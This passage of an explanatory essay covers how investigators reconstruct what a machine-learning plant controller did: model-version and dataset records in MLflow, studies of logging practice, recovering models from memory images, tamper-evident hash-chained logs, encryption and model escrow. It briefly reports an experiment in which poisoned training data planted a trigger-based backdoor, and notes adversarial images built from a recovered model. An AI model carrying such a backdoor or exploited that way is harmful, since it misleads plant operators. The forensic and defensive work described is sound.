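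Investigators next need to identify the model version. MLflow lets engineers refer to a version by an alias such as "champion" and change the model in service by pointing the alias at another version. If the controller's log contains only the alias, and an engineer moves it from version 12 to version 13 after the incident, an investigator who then loads "champion" gets the wrong model. A history of the alias would help, but a controller that loads its model only at start-up may keep running an older version for weeks after the alias has moved, so the controller itself has to log the hash of the file it loaded.

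Investigators can usually trace a model version to its training run, and most plants could not trace a PLC program to its origin as quickly. MLflow's registry links each version to the run or notebook that produced it, and if automatic logging was on, investigators can use the run to find the code and settings.

Investigators may also be unable to recover the training data. In MLflow, a dataset record contains a name, a short hash called a digest, the data's location and optionally a description of the columns and some summary statistics. The tool reloads the data from its original location, so if a technician has since filled a gap in the historian, the investigator gets the corrected values. A new digest would differ from the recorded one and reveal the change, but nobody could recover the original values from either digest.

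For a metadata-only dataset, MLflow computes the digest from the name, location and column description, so the digest stays the same if someone replaces the data at that location. For large evaluation sets, it computes the digest from a sample of rows. The digest in MLflow's example has eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values. That is enough to catch an accidental change, but someone substituting altered data could try small variations until one gave the same digest. A full 64-character hash would make this impractical.

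The last break in the record is between the trained model and its training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The same is true of a neural network that runs a battery. Even with every training example on file, an investigator can't look up which ones led it to discharge at low voltage.

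Losing the inputs does the most damage to an investigation, because even perfect training records can't show what the policy received at 16:07:00.

### What engineers log in practice

Programmers write far more logging into training code than into deployment code. Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 110 open-source projects and found about 21,000 logging statements, the lines of code that write messages to a log. They sorted a random sample of roughly 2,000 by hand, although their percentages imply a sample nearer 1,500. Training code contained 35.8 percent of the sampled statements and deployment code 3.7 percent. Most of the rest were in code that prepares data or has nothing to do with machine learning. Twenty-four projects contained no logging statements.

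The figure for deployment may even overstate how much useful logging the projects do. The examples of deployment logging that Foalem and colleagues give are messages that a model is going into service or that a check of its file has failed. None includes an input or a prediction.

However, the study counted lines of code, and a single line inside the battery's control loop would write 86,400 messages a day. Development of many open-source projects also stops once the model works, and half of the projects studied had 20 or fewer "stars", GitHub's measure of popularity. Companies with live systems probably log more. The study is good evidence that engineers who reuse open-source code shouldn't expect it to come with a decision log.

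For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners who run live systems. The practitioners came from six organisations, mostly banks, financial technology companies and online shops. Each group described real incidents and how its members had found the cause. Five of the seven groups tracked statistics about the inputs their models received, such as the share of missing values. The only group from industrial technology, four people at a small company, was not one of the five.

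The groups often had the information needed for a diagnosis, but nothing linked it to the alarm. Their companies routinely stored versions of code and settings, but when predictions suddenly shifted, an engineer had to think to compare the time of the shift with the times of recent changes. One participant said of the version history, "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it". That team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the software that imports data. Another team discovered after a few months that a faulty filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

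Two groups had software that automatically diagrammed how data moved between processing steps. One used its diagram to trace a drop in the number of samples to a particular filter. Most groups had no such overview and relied on memory, which is a particular problem when different teams own different parts of the system. A plant could make a similar overview for a learned controller by listing every meter, calculation and limit that feeds it.

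Leest and colleagues relied on focus groups and did not check participants' accounts against the companies' dashboards or incident records. Only one group was industrial, so the study also can't show how common these problems are in plants. But the missing connection between model versions and alarms is easy to believe, because the tools come from different suppliers and someone has to connect them. A plant could largely fix this by recording each change of model, setting or safety limit in the same log as its alarms.

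### Recovering a model from memory

If no version record survives, or if the policy kept learning on site and nobody saved its latest parameters, the model may still be in the controller's memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that recovers models from memory images, which are complete copies of a computer's main memory and GPU memory.

The program first searches main memory for the object that represents the whole model, then reads the list of layers and the number of parameters in each from that object. The parameters usually sit in the GPU's memory as long rows of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. So the program follows the stored addresses that lead from each layer to its parameters, and rejects candidates whose address or size doesn't fit. Finally, it loads the parameters into an empty model of the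 same structure on the investigator's computer.

The team tried this on five types of network in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks, and recovered all 30 models. The largest had about 95 million parameters. Recovery took one to eleven minutes with PyTorch and up to six hours with TensorFlow. Each recovered model matched the original's accuracy on test data. Two slightly different models can have the same accuracy, so an investigator would also want to replay some recorded decisions.

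Another experiment is more relevant to policies that learn during operation. The team took ten memory images, five minutes apart, while two models continued training. Partway through, they added poisoned data that taught the models to misread any traffic sign or picture carrying a certain mark. The copies recovered from later images had the same weakness as the live models. But if a policy updates every second, an image taken ten minutes after an accident contains a model that has changed 600 times since the accident.

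The program can also recover the numbers in the model's input layer. If the controller stopped immediately after the harmful command, these might be the inputs that led to it. Otherwise, newer inputs would probably have replaced them.

All of this depends on someone copying the memory before the controller loses power or a technician restarts it. Some processors also protect part of their memory from copying. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues tested models that classify images and text. Their program looks for Python objects, which a small policy compiled for a microcontroller would not have. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues address that kind of device and show that they can reconstruct a proprietary network from its compiled program.

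Recovering a model's parameters may not be enough to run it again. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose model had custom layers. An earlier recovery program retrieved all 9.3 million parameters but not the code needed to use them. The paper's new program also recovers the code from memory, finds the open-source model the developers started from, and applies the recovered model's differences to a fresh copy. It identified the right starting model for all 21 models in the test.

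This works because many developers adapt well-known vision and language models. A battery policy that an engineer designed from scratch might not derive from any public model, and the investigator would have to reconstruct the program by hand. The recovered code could still be valuable in a case like the battery's, where the fault was in the software that filled in missing readings.

Memory recovery is therefore a last resort, but preparing for it is inexpensive. A plant can use a spare controller to test whether copying the memory disturbs the controller's operation.

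### Grid, plant and machine-learning records compared

The table compares typical practice. Individual sites may do better or worse.

| | Grid | Process plant | Machine-learning tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | 1 millisecond for new plant recorders, 100 for single inverters | Varies by site, with no general rule | Whatever the server's clock provides |
| Inputs as used | No, only electrical measurements | Historian values, often compressed | Only with a serving log, otherwise statistics |
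| Software version | Listed for the more important systems | Change documents and program backups | Numbered, with a link to the training run |
| Configuration | Baseline for the more important systems | Change documents, sometimes out of date | Good for training, patchy for live limits and preprocessing |
| Retention | 10 or 20 days for recordings | Five years for the report, no period for the data | The owner decides, unless a law applies |
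| Protection against alteration | Neighbours' recordings serve as a check | Audit records of edits, if the historian keeps them | Hashes of code and data, but administrators can delete records |
| Independent access | NERC can request recordings | CSB, after serious accidents | By contract or legal order |
| Duty to investigate | NERC's event analysis | Within 48 hours where OSHA's rule applies | None in general |

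Machine-learning teams keep better version records than grid companies do. A model registry stores the model file itself, whereas a grid company's baseline only names the software. Engineers can also reinstall an earlier version in minutes, which makes it easy to test whether a recent update caused a problem.

They are also ahead in replay. If the battery policy takes a millisecond to compute a decision, a computer can replay a whole day in less than a minute and a half. GE Energy's engineers needed weeks to reproduce the alarm failure of 2003, and the CSB had to submerge a level transmitter in three different liquids. If somebody kept the inputs, a machine-learning engineer can run a thousand variations of a decision within an hour.

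Grid and plant investigators can check one party's records against another's, but a model's serving log, version history and drift statistics often all come from one company's servers, under one administrator's control. An electrical recorder also works without a programmer having to remember to add a logging call.

A plant with a learned controller could combine these strengths fairly cheaply by timestamping the serving log with the grid recorder's clock and storing the log outside the supplier's control. Operators and suppliers have several reasons not to want to record that much.

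### Storage and delays

Storage is a weak reason not to record numeric inputs, since the battery's inputs fit on an ordinary disk, but it is a reasonable objection for cameras. The usual solution is triggered capture, in which a recorder holds only the last few minutes of data, continually overwriting the oldest, and saves them when something goes wrong. Thirty small uncompressed frames a second take up about 9.2 MB, so a ten-minute recording needs 5.5 GB.

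A ten-minute loop would have covered the battery accident from the meter's failure onwards. A relay trip is an obvious trigger, but commands blocked by the safety layer and operator overrides matter too, because either may be the only sign of a near miss. Triggered capture should therefore supplement the continuous record of numeric inputs rather than replace it.

Delay is a more serious concern, because a slow disk can hold up a command if the control program has to wait for each record to be written. To avoid this, the control program can put each record in a queue in memory and leave a separate program to write it to disk. If the queue is full, the control program should drop the record and carry on. Numbering the records lets investigators distinguish missing records from a period when nothing happened.

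The recorder could also give an intruder a way into the controller. A data diode prevents this by letting data travel in only one direction, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. But the receiver can't send back a request for a lost record. If one record in 10,000 goes missing, the battery loses about nine a day. Sending every record twice reduces this to about one every three years if the losses are independent. Faults often destroy several records in a row, so the second copy should follow some seconds later.

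### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator, a supplier or an intruder may have a reason to change a log after an accident. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each record $r_t$ receives a hash that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, r_t),$$

where *H* is the hash function and ∥ means that the computer joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone changes the voltage in the record for 16:07:00 from 96 to 106 percent, that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

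Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from 16:07:00 onwards. To guard against this, the controller sends its latest hash to an outsider, such as the grid operator or an insurer. The outsider learns nothing about the plant from the hash, but can use it later to show that the log has changed. If the controller sends a hash every hour on the hour, a dishonest insider has 53 minutes after the accident to rewrite the record. Sending one every minute leaves less than a minute and adds up to only 46 KB a day.

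A hash chain would also have let the technician make the honest correction by adding the neighbouring meter's readings as new records, with a note, but not replace the old records unnoticed. The chain can't show that a record was true when it was written, so a frozen meter's reading of 96 percent would still have a valid hash.

### Data worth stealing

An attacker could study a complete record of a plant's inputs, limits and model to find readings that make the controller misbehave. The recovery experiments show that this is realistic. After reconstructing the drone's model, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues used it to design altered images, which fooled the model 82 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues also describe attacks that become possible once someone has reconstructed a network.

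An archive puts years of data in one place, often on an office network that more people can reach. Keeping no records would not remove the danger, because an intruder could still find the model in the controller. Public-key encryption can reduce the risk considerably. The controller locks each record with one key, and only a second key, which the owner keeps offline, can open it. An intruder who takes over the controller can then read new data as they arrive but not the archive. If the policy uses cameras, the owner can also delete ordinary footage of workers after a few days and keep only the periods around incidents.

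An owner who loses the second key also loses the evidence. The owner could leave a sealed copy of the key with a lawyer or the insurer, and should check once a year that the copy still opens the archive.

### Trade secrets and escrow

Suppliers may refuse to hand over a model because a competitor could copy it. This concern is reasonable, since training a good controller can take years of plant data. Georgia Tech, where much of the work on memory recovery took place, notes that investigators often can't get access to proprietary networks without considerable legal intervention. By the time a court has ruled, a supplier that keeps only recent versions may have deleted the one investigators need.

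A supplier can use escrow to preserve a model without immediately disclosing it. The supplier deposits each version with a third party, which releases it only under agreed conditions, such as an injury, a large loss of power or a regulator's request. Software buyers have long used the same arrangement for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

For a learned controller, the deposit should contain everything that replay requires, including the parameters, preprocessing code, safety limits and compiled program. The supplier should make the deposit before the version takes control. The controller should log the same hash that the escrow agent receives, because otherwise the supplier could deposit one model and run another. For a policy that retrains daily, software would have to make the deposits automatically.

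An untested deposit may be useless. The agent should load each version, or at least a random sample of them, and check that it reproduces a few recorded decisions. This would reveal a missing library or a damaged file while the supplier can still replace it.

If a supplier objects to releasing the model even after an accident, the agent can run it on the investigator's inputs and return only the outputs. That is enough for replay and most counterfactual tests, including the test with the corrected voltage in the battery case. The supplier may want to limit the number of runs, because someone with enough inputs and outputs could train a model to imitate the original. A few thousand runs would be enough for an investigator who already suspects a particular meter, but may be too few for one who doesn't know which of 500 inputs to suspect.
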